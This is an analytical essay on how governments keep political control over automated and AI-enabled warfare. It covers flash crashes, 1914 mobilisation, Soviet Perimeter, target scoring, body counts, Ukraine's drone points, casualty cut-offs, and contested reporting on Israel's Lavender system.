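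The crash is good evidence that automated systems can drive one another into behaviour their owners do not want, but some accounts exaggerate it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* puts the fall at more than 9 percent in five minutes, which seems to include losses from earlier in the day, and names high-frequency algorithms as the main cause. But the regulators' account begins with one firm's very large sale and a person's instruction to ignore the price. The military equivalent might be a careless government order as easily as an unforeseen clash between machines.

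Defense One (2015) concludes from the market crash that armed forces should keep people in the loop as a "human circuit breaker". It compares the crash with a 1983 incident in which a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his superiors. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov distrusted the new system, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and learned that the ground radars had detected nothing. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at even and reported a malfunction. Of the two incidents, only Petrov's supports relying on human judgement, because he had minutes to think. In the crash, software stopped the fall in futures prices before any person could have.

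Such a pause would be hard to reproduce in war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that an exchange can stop everyone at once because it controls trading centrally, while no one controls both armies. If A alone pauses, B can keep firing. The Center proposes that treaties require a circuit breaker in all military AI systems. It would pause or scale back attacks, while surveillance continued, if an index of escalation rose too fast. The index might count combatants, fronts and types of weapon. The Center admits that an aggressor might win ground without tripping the breaker. An aggressor could also trip it on purpose, by seizing the bridge in the first hour and then escalating until the pause protected its gain. Each side would have to trust software it could not inspect.

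Markets also have a way to recover that wars lack. Falling prices attract buyers, and the losses of 6 May largely reversed within the day. Missile strikes bring no similar correction, and nobody can reverse the deaths. But traders can pass the same contract back and forth thousands of times, while a missile must fly to its target and then be replaced, which the munitions shortages of 2026 showed can be difficult. A flash war fought with missiles would therefore slow down or run out of weapons, though perhaps after doing terrible damage. One fought through computer networks would have fewer physical limits and would resemble the crash more closely.

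### Mobilisation in July and August 1914

By 1914 Europe's governments had built fast, elaborate systems for mobilizing their armies, and historians have long argued about whether governments lost control of the decision for war as a result. Each general staff had worked out which trains would carry which reservists to the frontier. Germany's plan assumed a war on two fronts. Most of the army would attack France through Luxembourg and Belgium while Russia was still assembling its forces, and German troops had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days. In 1913 the German staff had stopped updating its alternative plan, which would have sent most of the army against Russia.

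On 1 August 1914, a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke refused, saying that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men and that the attempt would produce a disorderly crowd without supplies. The Kaiser then ordered the advance into Luxembourg to stop, although a small party had already crossed the border. Late that evening, a message from King George V showed that the offer had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead.

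This is an ambiguous case of machinery overruling a head of state. The Kaiser had no acceptable alternative, because his staff had let the plan to deploy east lapse a year earlier, but he did get the halt he ordered, and the matter ended when news from London showed that the offer wasn't real. We don't know what would have happened if it had been. Hermann von Staab, a German railway general, later wrote a book to show that the railways could have turned much of the army east. If he was right, Moltke's refusal owed more to his own judgment than to the limits of the railways.

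Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91), rejects the idea that mobilisation timetables dragged unwilling leaders into war. He argues that the statesmen understood what mobilisation meant. Russia's leaders knew that general mobilisation would very probably bring war with Germany, and they ordered it because they had come to think war was unavoidable. Tsar Nicholas II's actions support this argument because they show that he still had a choice. He approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, and approved it again the next day.

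Trachtenberg's argument is stronger for Russia than for Germany. Russia could have kept a mobilised army behind its own border while diplomats talked, whereas the German plan went almost straight from mobilisation to an attack on Belgium. Germany's military planners had tied mobilisation to the attack years before, which narrowed the chancellor's choice, but he still knew that mobilisation meant war.

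Trachtenberg's claim that leaders chose war depends on their having understood what their orders would set off. A minister could learn in an afternoon what the railway plan would do. With automated forces, a minister may get no reliable answer about how A's software will behave against B's, because the engineers don't know either. The railways also took days to assemble an army, which left leaders time to exchange telegrams, reconsider and cancel orders.

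### Decisions that leaders make in advance

Some decisions can't wait for a leader, so governments delegate them in advance. Hoffman thinks cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles make this clearly necessary. Governments have the longest experience of such delegation with nuclear forces. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him or had cut them off from him. He chose the commanders and set the conditions, and he could withdraw the authority as long as he could reach them. Once he couldn't, a commander had to judge whether the conditions had been met. Governments that promise to leave nuclear decisions to people, as the United States and China did in 2024, can still delegate those decisions to commanders in this way.

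The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system it brought into service in the mid-1980s. Outsiders know of it largely from interviews with Soviet officers and designers, including Valery Yarynich, who worked on nuclear command systems. By their accounts, the leadership would activate Perimeter during a crisis. It would then use sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, it would give a few officers in a deep bunker the authority to launch. They could send up command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers also considered a fully automatic version, like the "dead hand" of popular accounts, but according to those interviewed, the Soviet Union did not adopt it.

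Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to give leaders more time. A leader who saw a warning like Petrov's would otherwise be under pressure to launch on warning, for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. Perimeter let him wait to see whether the missiles were real, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival. This is the best example of automation protecting a political choice, but it works only if the leader trusts the system enough to wait. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it did little to deter other countries.

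The leader chooses whether to activate such a system and what should count as an attack. After the links fail, no one above the officers in the bunker can change the targets, accept an offer of peace or decide that retaliation has become pointless. Whether it has is hard to judge, because the threat was meant to prevent an attack and has already failed. The officers could still refuse to launch, but they would know almost nothing about who had attacked or what remained of their country.

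Conventional forces could end up with a cruder arrangement. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which leaders show toughness in negotiations by programming stricter "red lines" into their drones. Automated conflicts multiply, and the machines keep fighting as the populations die out. The first step is plausible because a threat is more convincing when the person making it can't take it back. Country A might program its drones to fire on any vehicle that crosses a river, and country B might program its own to fire on any drone that does. Both governments would have chosen their rules deliberately, but if the wind carried one of A's drones across the river, those rules could start a war that neither government chose.

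Scharre told 80,000 Hours that officers can work with ambiguous guidance, such as permission to defend themselves combined with an instruction not to start a war. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that they might. Until someone shows that they do, a government gives up more control by delegating to software than by delegating to an officer, even if both receive the same rule.

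### Whether automation changes the nature of war

Military writers distinguish war's nature (what makes it war) from its character (how people fight it at a given time). Hoffman describes war's nature as a violent, political contest between opposing wills. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, told an AI conference that he was starting to believe AI would change war's nature as well as its character.

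Hoffman largely agrees with Work and uses Clausewitz's trinity to structure his argument. Faster attacks may force governments to delegate their responses, which weakens political direction. Intelligent machines may supply some of the judgement that Clausewitz expected from a gifted commander. If robots do more of the fighting, the public may care less about a war, because voters who lose no sons or daughters have less reason to demand peace. A government could then start a war more easily and keep it going longer, whether or not automation also makes attacks faster.

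Hoffman argues that these changes, though only of degree, are changes in war's nature. He relies on Echevarria, who argues that new weapons can raise or lower the violence and uncertainty of war, and that the relative strength of war's internal tendencies can shift. Hoffman asks whether the usual standard is too high if it requires one of those tendencies to disappear. His later article, *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, calls war's nature "largely enduring" but "not immutable", and suggests that machine calculation may one day merit being counted as a new element in war.

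Stricter followers of Clausewitz reply that only the character of war changes. In their view, war is still a political clash of human wills, and machines change how those wills clash. Hoffman's 2017 article ends close to this position. He writes that war will remain an instrument of policy as long as people direct it, write the code and maintain the machines.

Having people write the code does little to ensure that political aims guide a war. An engineer who set a ten-second response rule three years before a war over a province did not decide what that war was for. The claim that war is always political is safer as a description, because even a flash war that neither government could stop would grow out of a political quarrel and orders that both governments gave.

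## Turning a war aim into instructions for machines

A government's war aim passes through several groups of people before it reaches the engineer who configures the targeting software. Each group restates the aim in terms the next can act on, and each restatement leaves something out. Suppose again that state A wants its neighbour B to sign over a province, and wants to achieve this without wrecking the towns or bringing B's ally into the war.

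### From the cabinet to the software

In its political guidance, the cabinet writes that B must recognise A's rule over the province and adds the two conditions about the towns and the ally. Ministers may have agreed on this wording for different reasons. One wants the province's coal and would settle for a lease on the mines, while another wants a victory before an election and would not accept a lease. The guidance doesn't record how far either would bargain, so nobody further down the chain of command can tell which lesser concession would be acceptable.

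A's senior commander then writes a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended result. It lets subordinates improvise when their orders no longer fit the situation. The commander writes that B's army must be unable to hold the province. This is a sensible reading of the guidance, but it commits A to one explanation of why B would sign. B might also have signed in return for money or the use of a port, and the commander has no authority to offer either.

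The commander's staff turns the intent into a campaign plan. They decide to cut off supplies to B's army and then destroy its artillery, guessing that B's troops will withdraw once they run short of shells. They write this guess into the plan as an assumption, and the officers who work on the later phases may never see how uncertain it was.

Targeting officers, with help from analysts and lawyers, list and rank the categories of targets. Bridges are on the list because B's supplies cross them. If B's trucks start using a ford instead, the bridges stay on the list until someone remembers that the supplies were the reason for listing them.

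Finally, engineers, contractors and operators choose the software settings. They give each category a weight, set how certain an identification must be before the software recommends a strike, and mark areas as off limits. "Do not provoke B's ally" might become an off-limits strip 20 kilometres wide along the ally's border. But the ally may care much more about its technicians at a power station far outside the strip.

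The cabinet can lose control of something important even if nobody in this chain exceeds their authority. How to persuade B is a political question, and here the commander, the staff and whoever chose the weights have answered most of it. Officers restated war aims in this way long before computers. But an officer ordered to destroy a bridge could ask why, whereas software that ranks targets by weight has no access to the reason unless someone supplies it.

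Automation also reduces the number of people who pass orders down. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) draws on four years of watching the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting. It cites a finding that the corps's fire support staff did with 20 people what had taken many more during the Iraq War. Pfaff expects staff who no longer assemble their picture of the battlefield by hand to spend more time asking what it means, but their commander could instead use the time saved to strike more targets.

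*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a way to make the last step more deliberate. The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients say how doctors should treat them once they can no longer decide for themselves. Military decision-makers would authorise a system's future actions in a similar document, after watching the system in simulations that slow down fast engagements and speed up slow patrols. In A's case, the simulations might reveal the gap in the border strip before the war, but they would not show whether destroying bridges would make B sign, because predicting that would require a reliable model of B's cabinet.

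### An end that no sensor observes

Many automated systems work well because they can measure whether they have succeeded, as a thermostat does by measuring the temperature of the room. Progress towards A's aim is harder to measure because the aim is a decision by B's government, which will happen once or not at all. B's ministers have good reason to seem more determined than they are, and they may not know themselves what they would accept. Spies and intercepted calls can give A some evidence of their thinking, but the ministers can later change their minds.

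Pfaff borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as the type of a vehicle in a photograph, has a right answer, and more data and computing power often help to find it. A mystery, such as what an enemy intends, may remain a mystery however much data arrives, and people may not know when they have solved it. More relevant information can even widen the range of plausible probabilities. If A learns that B's finance minister has secretly met the generals, both a peace offer and a larger offensive may seem more plausible.

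A plan's outcome doesn't prove whether the plan was sound. Pfaff points out that a plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a spurious correlation. So although A can test how well its software recognises tanks, it has no comparable way to test how well the software predicts B's decisions.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* applies this problem to military organisations. It lists eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, including clear feedback on well-defined goals. In war, the goals are ambiguous and disputed, so armed forces measure their own performance instead. A's forces will tend to count destroyed bridges because these can be counted.

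### Objectives and limits

A's engineers can put the cabinet's wishes into software as objectives or limits. An objective is a score to maximise, so the software picks the options that score highest. A limit excludes an option whatever its score. The research system in *A hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning framework with high-level guidance* uses both. A language model in the role of commander receives an objective, some hard constraints and some softer preferences. Its decisions reach the rest of the system through reward shaping, which adds or subtracts points for particular behaviour, and action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the available options.

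The choice of score can change everything on a target list. Suppose A has enough missiles for three strikes, and an analyst scores six possible targets from 0 to 10:

| Target | In a town? | Damage to B's army | Pressure on B's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery park | No | 8 | 1 |
| Road bridge | Yes | 7 | 3 |
| Ammunition depot | No | 6 | 2 |
| Army headquarters | No | 5 | 5 |
| Power station | Yes | 3 | 8 |
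| Oil terminal | No | 1 | 9 |

If the software maximises damage to B's army, it recommends the artillery park, the bridge and the depot. If it maximises pressure on B's leaders, it recommends the oil terminal, the power station and the headquarters. The lists share no targets, although both serve the aim of making B sign.

A limit that forbids strikes in towns changes the first list to the artillery park, the depot and the headquarters, and the second to the oil terminal, the headquarters and the depot. If the engineers instead subtract three points for any strike in a town, the bridge's military score falls from 7 to 4. The first list is then the same as under the limit, so a minister who inspected it could not tell which rule the engineers had used. But if a new estimate raises the bridge's original score to 9, it scores 6 after the penalty and returns to the list ahead of the headquarters,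 whereas the limit would still exclude it. A cabinet that asks its forces to avoid the towns therefore needs to know whether the engineers built a limit or a penalty.

The headquarters is on three of these four lists because it does fairly well on both scores. But if A wants B's general to be able to order his troops out of the province, it should probably spare the headquarters, and neither score reflects that.

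A score to maximise also has no natural stopping point. Once A has destroyed the first three targets, the software can rank the next three. A could add a threshold so that the software stops recommending strikes on the supply route once fewer than 200 tonnes a day get through. That would set a definite limit, though 200 tonnes would still be a guess about what would persuade B.

Limits are easier than purposes to pass down the chain of command intact. An officer can check on a map whether a strike fell inside a town, but not whether it brought B closer to signing. This is one reason governments often write their rules on civilian harm as limits. Limits cover only what a government refuses to do, however, so a cabinet that sets them and leaves the scores to its staff has let the staff decide how the war is supposed to achieve its aim.

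### Why cheaper prediction could make judgment more valuable

According to the review *Game Theory in Defence Applications*, the payoffs in military models usually depend on the value of targets, the value of resources and the priority of objectives. Someone has to supply these values before the calculation starts. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this work judgment in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) and argue that AI makes it more important. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), set out much of the reasoning.

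*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* divides a decision into four parts. Data are information about the world. Prediction fills in missing information, whether by forecasting or by recognising a tank in a blurred image. Judgment determines what the possible outcomes are worth, and action carries out the choice. In the paper's example, a weather forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it. Similarly, software might predict that a strike on the power station would black out the province for a month, but deciding whether A should want that requires judgment.

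In economics, when one good gets cheaper, demand rises for the goods used with it. Cheaper bread, for example, leads people to buy more butter. Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, so armed forces will make more of them, and each is useless until someone has decided what to do about it. Demand for good data and judgment should therefore rise. Goldfarb and Lindsay see a precedent in guided weapons, which allowed smaller forces to hit targets more precisely but required more complex command.

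Who makes the judgments depends on whether people can make them in advance. If commanders can specify exactly when to fire, machines can apply that one decision to thousands of cases, and power moves up the chain of command. If the cases vary too much, someone has to judge each prediction separately, and more of that work falls to junior officers.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how difficult the judgment is and how good the data are. Logistics has clear goals and plentiful data, so machines can take over much of it. Strategy and command have neither, which gives people the advantage. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but require difficult judgments, so they suit people working with machines. Automation is risky where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a weapon may fire on bystanders it has misidentified.

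This classification assumes that the difficulty of a judgment depends on the task. The six targets suggest that an organisation can make a difficult judgment look easy by writing down a score. Software with good data could pursue a well-defined goal such as "Maximise damage to B's army", but setting that goal does not make it any easier to get B to sign.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect the enemy to respond. If A's strength is clear judgment, B has reason to spread disinformation, corrupt A's data, pursue aims A did not anticipate, or put its guns where striking them would cause an outcry. Wars between automated forces could then become longer and less decisive, contrary to predictions of hyperwar. They expect political ends and military means to become harder to tell apart as civilian leaders get involved in technical details and officers in political questions.

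Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about systems that classify and forecast. Language models in 2026 can also draft a commander's intent, propose scores for targets and give reasons for them, so a machine can do much of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay assigned to people. But it still can't determine what A's government wants. If the cabinet asks a model how many missiles a town is worth and adopts the answer, the cabinet has made the judgment, however carelessly. Their argument is therefore stronger as a claim about authority than as a forecast of who will do the work.

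One of the eight conditions in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* is that machine learning suits tasks without long chains of reasoning that draw on wide background knowledge. This condition is also dated, since models in 2026 can manage such chains in mathematics and programming. But even better models would still lack feedback about B's cabinet.

A more damaging objection is that valuable judgment may go unused. Suppose A's targeting staff has five hours a day to review recommendations. They could spend half an hour on each of ten recommendations, but only 30 seconds on each of 600. Careful judgment may be more valuable than ever in the second case, but each strike gets much less of it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* acknowledges that AI could, in a perfect world, free people for higher-level choices, but contrasts this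 with automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Rivalry with a near-equal opponent adds to the pressure to skip careful review.

Goldfarb and Lindsay partly anticipate this when they warn that if judgment is spread widely enough, everyone shares responsibility and no one in particular can be held to it. Their economic argument gives armed forces a good reason to invest in judgment, but it does not show that armed forces will do so.

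### Whether command needs reasoning that machines lack

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that decisions in war require abductive logic, that machine learning relies on inductive logic, and that neither can replace the other. Induction generalises from many cases. If B's trucks have used the north road on most nights, they will probably use it tonight. Abduction starts from something unexpected and looks for an explanation. If the road is empty tonight, B may be preparing to withdraw, or it may have discovered A's sensor. A record of ordinary nights contains neither explanation. Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data or computing power will not make AI fit for tactical or strategic command.

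Pfaff thinks AI systems are particularly useful for abductive reasoning. He imagines a model that flags a group of armoured vehicles as too scattered for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then have the model look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. Because people supply the hypotheses in this example, it supports dividing the work between people and machines more than it refutes Hunter and Bowen. But Pfaff also expects some systems to generate explanations themselves.

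By 2026 language models can infer causes in some fields. When a program crashes in an unfamiliar way, a model can suggest explanations, test them and discard the ones that fail. How a model was trained doesn't establish what it can do, though Hunter and Bowen could reply that it acquired this ability by induction from vast amounts of text. A commander benefits from the right explanation for an empty road however the system found it. Hunter and Bowen's claim now looks too strong as a categorical claim about machine learning.

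They also rely on undecidability, the mathematical result that no algorithm can answer certain questions in every case. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is complex enough to contain such questions, and war is hardly simpler. But the proof only rules out a procedure guaranteed to give the right answer in every case, and human generals can't offer that guarantee either.

Hunter and Bowen's case is stronger where nobody can check the explanation. A programmer can test an explanation of a bug by running the repaired program. A's commander can look for the missing trucks on another road, but even if he finds them, B may have sent them there to mislead him. Hunter and Bowen cite a human player's victory over a leading Go program in 2023. The player exploited a weakness the program had not shown against ordinary opponents. An enemy will look for such weaknesses, and B's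 cabinet will not confirm afterwards which of A's theories about it were correct. People have the same difficulty, so this is a reason to distrust confident explanations of B's intentions from people as well as machines.

### The body count in Vietnam

When armed forces can't observe progress toward a political purpose, they often use an output measure instead, a count of their own activity or its immediate results. Target counts were one such measure in the 2026 war with Iran. The best-known example is the American body count in Vietnam, which people compiled and reported with little help from machines.

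The United States wanted North Vietnam to abandon its attempt to take over the South. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, planned to kill enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them, on the theory that it would eventually give up. The war had few front lines whose movement could show who was winning, so the number of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress.

In Vietnam, officers' careers came to depend on the body count, which gave them reason to inflate it and to count dead civilians as enemy soldiers. In Operation Speedy Express, in 1968 and 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had killed between 5,000 and 7,000 civilians. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had held command in Vietnam, 61 percent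 of those who replied thought that units had often inflated the count.

Even an accurate count of enemy losses would have been a poor measure of progress, because Hanoi could limit its losses by choosing when to fight, and it alone decided how many it would accept. In April 1967, nine months before the Tet Offensive, Westmoreland told President Johnson that enemy losses had apparently overtaken replacements in most of South Vietnam. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells a joke by the historian James Willbanks about Pentagon officials who in 1967 fed everything they could count into a computer, from ships to ammunition. In the usual telling, they asked when they would win in Vietnam, and the computer calculated that they had won in 1965.

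Better software would have added up the dead more reliably, but it would not have corrected the theory of how those deaths would affect Hanoi's decision. That theory was part of the commander's intent, which was set well above the officers who did the counting.

### Ukraine's points for drone units

Ukraine measures output more carefully. Its drone units upload video of their strikes, officials check it, and the units earn points they can exchange for drones and other equipment through a state-run online market. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points. That year the government raised the reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six, and later to twelve.

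Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said that the first increase had, within a month, doubled the number of Russian soldiers killed. But he was an official describing his own scheme, and Russia was also relying more on small groups of infantry and less on armoured columns, which would have changed what drone pilots hit anyway. Still, it is plausible that units short of drones respond when they are offered more as a reward.

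Video makes the Ukrainian count harder to inflate than the American one, and the government can change the point values when its priorities change. The scheme can also reflect political considerations. A unit that helps to capture a soldier alive earns far more points than one that kills him, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own. But the scheme still favours what a camera can record, and a unit whose presence discourages an attack has no video to submit. Some soldiers have also complained that units compete for credit or strike vehicles that others have already disabled.

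Setting the values counts as a choice by the standards that apply to other wartime decisions, because the government has alternatives, it can revise the values, and the units seem to respond to them. The government would have even tighter control if it loaded the values into drones that select their own targets, because no pilot could ignore a change. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that settling judgments in advance concentrates power at the top would then apply almost exactly.

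In setting point values, the government is mostly choosing a military aim. Ukraine's political purpose, to survive as an independent state and end the invasion, was the same whether a Russian infantryman was worth two points or twelve. In January 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, said he wanted Russia to lose 50,000 soldiers a month. The hope that Moscow will stop once its losses become too heavy resembles Westmoreland's theory about Hanoi, but Ukraine depends on it less. Killing Russian soldiers before they reach Ukrainian trenches helps Ukraine hold its ground even if Moscow never changes its mind.

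The values can therefore express a government's purpose only where its units can achieve that purpose and film the result. Returning prisoners meets this condition, but the terms on which Ukraine would accept peace do not, and its leaders have to decide them separately.

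## Setting acceptable costs in advance

A's cabinet has told its forces not to wreck the towns, but an officer who wants to strike the bridge needs more exact guidance. If the strike would probably kill four people in nearby houses, the officer has to know whether that is too many and whether the strike needs higher approval. Armed forces settle much of this before the fighting, with a legal test, an estimate of the likely deaths and a rule about who may approve the strike.

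### From a judgment to a number

The legal test is proportionality. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty but accept the rule. The test is based on what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike that kills more people than anyone foresaw is not unlawful for that reason alone.

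The treaty sets no ratio between civilian lives and destroyed guns, so two conscientious officers could disagree about the bridge. It also allows only military advantage to be weighed against civilian harm. A's government might want to black out the province to frighten B's ministers, but on the usual reading that pressure doesn't count. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites media reports that Israel's targeting software in Gaza listed some civilian buildings as "power targets", and that Israel attacked them so that shocked civilians would put pressure on Hamas.

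Because the legal test of proportionality applies to each attack, a commander can pass it every time and still kill more people in total than the government thinks the province is worth. A separate legal limit on self-defence covers a war as a whole, but it does not set a figure that targeting officers can use.

Attackers also have to take precautions. According to Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, they must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and consider other targets, tactics and weapons that would achieve the same effect with less harm. Feasibility depends partly on the time available, and a faster pace of strikes leaves less time for each strike.

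Planners predict the harm with a collateral damage estimate. Defense Daily reports that American analysts study how civilians move around a target and planners compare the effects of different weapons. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes programs that simulate blast, heat and fragments, then draw the result on a map as a jagged shape, sometimes called a "splat". A's planners might find that a large bomb on the bridge would probably kill nine people and a smaller one four, and recommend the smaller one.

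The estimate can also determine who approves a strike. Adams (2017) describes the American non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the largest number of expected civilian deaths per target that a given decision-maker may approve. A strike expected to exceed it needs approval from the highest levels of government, which can take days when the operators have minutes. If A sets the value at five, the officer can approve the smaller bomb but needs government approval for the larger one.

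A cut-off limits the authority to strike, but it doesn't determine whether a strike is proportionate. A strike below the cut-off, with four expected civilian deaths, may be excessive if B has already stopped using the bridge, while a strike above it, with thirty, may be lawful if the target is a missile battery about to fire on a city.

The number can still express a political judgment quite precisely. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) quotes Peter Gersten, an American general in the air war against the Islamic State, as saying that the number would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. Governments can also change the number as their plans change. When the United States began to tolerate more civilian deaths in that war, Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) noted that the change matched a revised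 strategy of recapturing Ramadi and pressuring Raqqa.

The Pentagon later removed cut-off values from its doctrine and says its estimation process is rigorous. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Defense Daily that the values had forced officials to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable in a given theatre. She has a point. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still includes a casualty estimation worksheet, but an officer can learn little from an estimate of four deaths about what the government will accept.

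### Why a limit per strike does not set the total

Suppose A keeps its limit at five civilian deaths per strike, and its strikes kill one civilian each on average. At 10 strikes a day, A's forces kill 10 × 30 = 300 civilians in 30 days. At 300 strikes a day, they kill 9,000, without any officer exceeding the limit or any minister changing it. A leader who limits only the deaths per strike has therefore not limited the total, which also depends on the number of strikes.

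The average of one death is invented, but the two rates come from a European general who told The Economist, "We are moving from ten targets a day to 300", and added that the aspiration was 3,000. He was talking about targets, and an army may not have enough bombs to strike them all.

Better software might reduce the deaths per strike, and The Economist judges that American and Israeli systems are far better at this than their predecessors. But if A carries out thirty times as many strikes, it would have to cut the average to one death in every 30 strikes to keep the total at 300. A tenfold improvement would be remarkable but would still leave 900 dead.

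However, speed raises the total number of civilian deaths only if A ends up striking more targets than it otherwise would have. If A has a fixed list of 3,000 targets, then at one civilian death per strike, 3,000 civilians die whether the strikes take 300 days or 10. The faster campaign might even save lives if B gave up sooner.

Target lists tend to grow when militaries have the means to extend them. The Economist reports that during Israel's 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006, generals complained that the "bank" of targets had run out, and military intelligence responded by finding ways to produce more. When the process is slow, officers have to choose the targets that matter most. Speeding it up lets them keep adding targets that may contribute very little to the war aim but come with the same allowance of civilian deaths as the more important ones.

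A government could limit the total directly, and Israel briefly did something like this in Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes an order of 8 October 2023 that let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day. With up to 20 permitted per strike, that allowed 25 strikes a day at the maximum risk. The military removed the cap after two days. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, warned that officers might read the cap as a quota. A government could also require forces that reach a cap to ask it whether to go on. They might lose some targets while they waited, but the government would have to look at the total.

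### Lavender and the bombing of Gaza

After Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted some 250 on 7 October 2023, Israel loosened its limits while increasing its rate of attack. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call how a program called Lavender helped find people to bomb.

By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data. It then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to one. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a target, and the list of targets held 37,000 names at its peak. About two weeks into the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had identified 90 percent of them correctly. The army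 then let its staff adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The sources said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior member, and that on several occasions it accepted more than 100 to kill a senior commander. Other software alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home, where the army usually bombed him.

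If the 10 percent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not members. But the rate comes from a sample at one threshold. The sources said that officers lowered the threshold on some days and that this added police and civil defence workers to the list, so the share of errors probably rose. Checking that a voice was male could not reveal that the man was a civilian. The full allowance for civilian deaths also applied to people listed by mistake, so the army could accept 20 civilian deaths to kill another civilian.

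The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and say an entry in it can never be the sole basis for identifying a target. They say an analyst must examine each case independently, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. They also deny approving civilian deaths by category, and say their procedures require a separate proportionality assessment for every strike.

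Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The IDF told the Guardian that it used no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But Human Rights Watch found a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the presentation described Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

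The claims about civilian deaths now have stronger support than the claims about the software. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed military records, and found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed after that day. The evidence on Lavender is more mixed. Three officers said that some units treated anyone listed in it as a confirmed militant, while others required more evidence, such as overhearing the person talk about his role in Hamas. The military replied that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Both accounts could be partly true if the written procedure required a check that hurried units skipped.

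Nobody outside the military has confirmed the 37,000 names, the 10 percent error rate or the 20-second reviews, or established how many strikes began with Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't settle such claims without full access to the IDF's systems.

### Who chose the thresholds

The casualty limit of 20 came before Lavender began producing targets in large numbers, so the number of targets can't have caused it. Hamas had no comparable system, so an automated rival didn't cause it either. A senior officer told Kingsley that the military leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. That fits the contest between A and B, in which a government gives up more restraints as the stakes rise, whether or not either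 side automates.

The generals issued the order, but ministers were also involved. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu promised the same day to turn the places where Hamas operated into rubble, and political leaders sometimes approved the strikes that endangered more than 100 people. Most likely, commanders chose the number in a political climate that favoured it and the government let it stand.

Lavender's rating threshold, by contrast, seems to have changed because of pressure for more targets. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that "in a day without targets" his unit attacked at a lower threshold. Another source said he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank. If these accounts are accurate,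 the definition of a militant expanded and contracted with the workload, and fairly junior officers controlled it.

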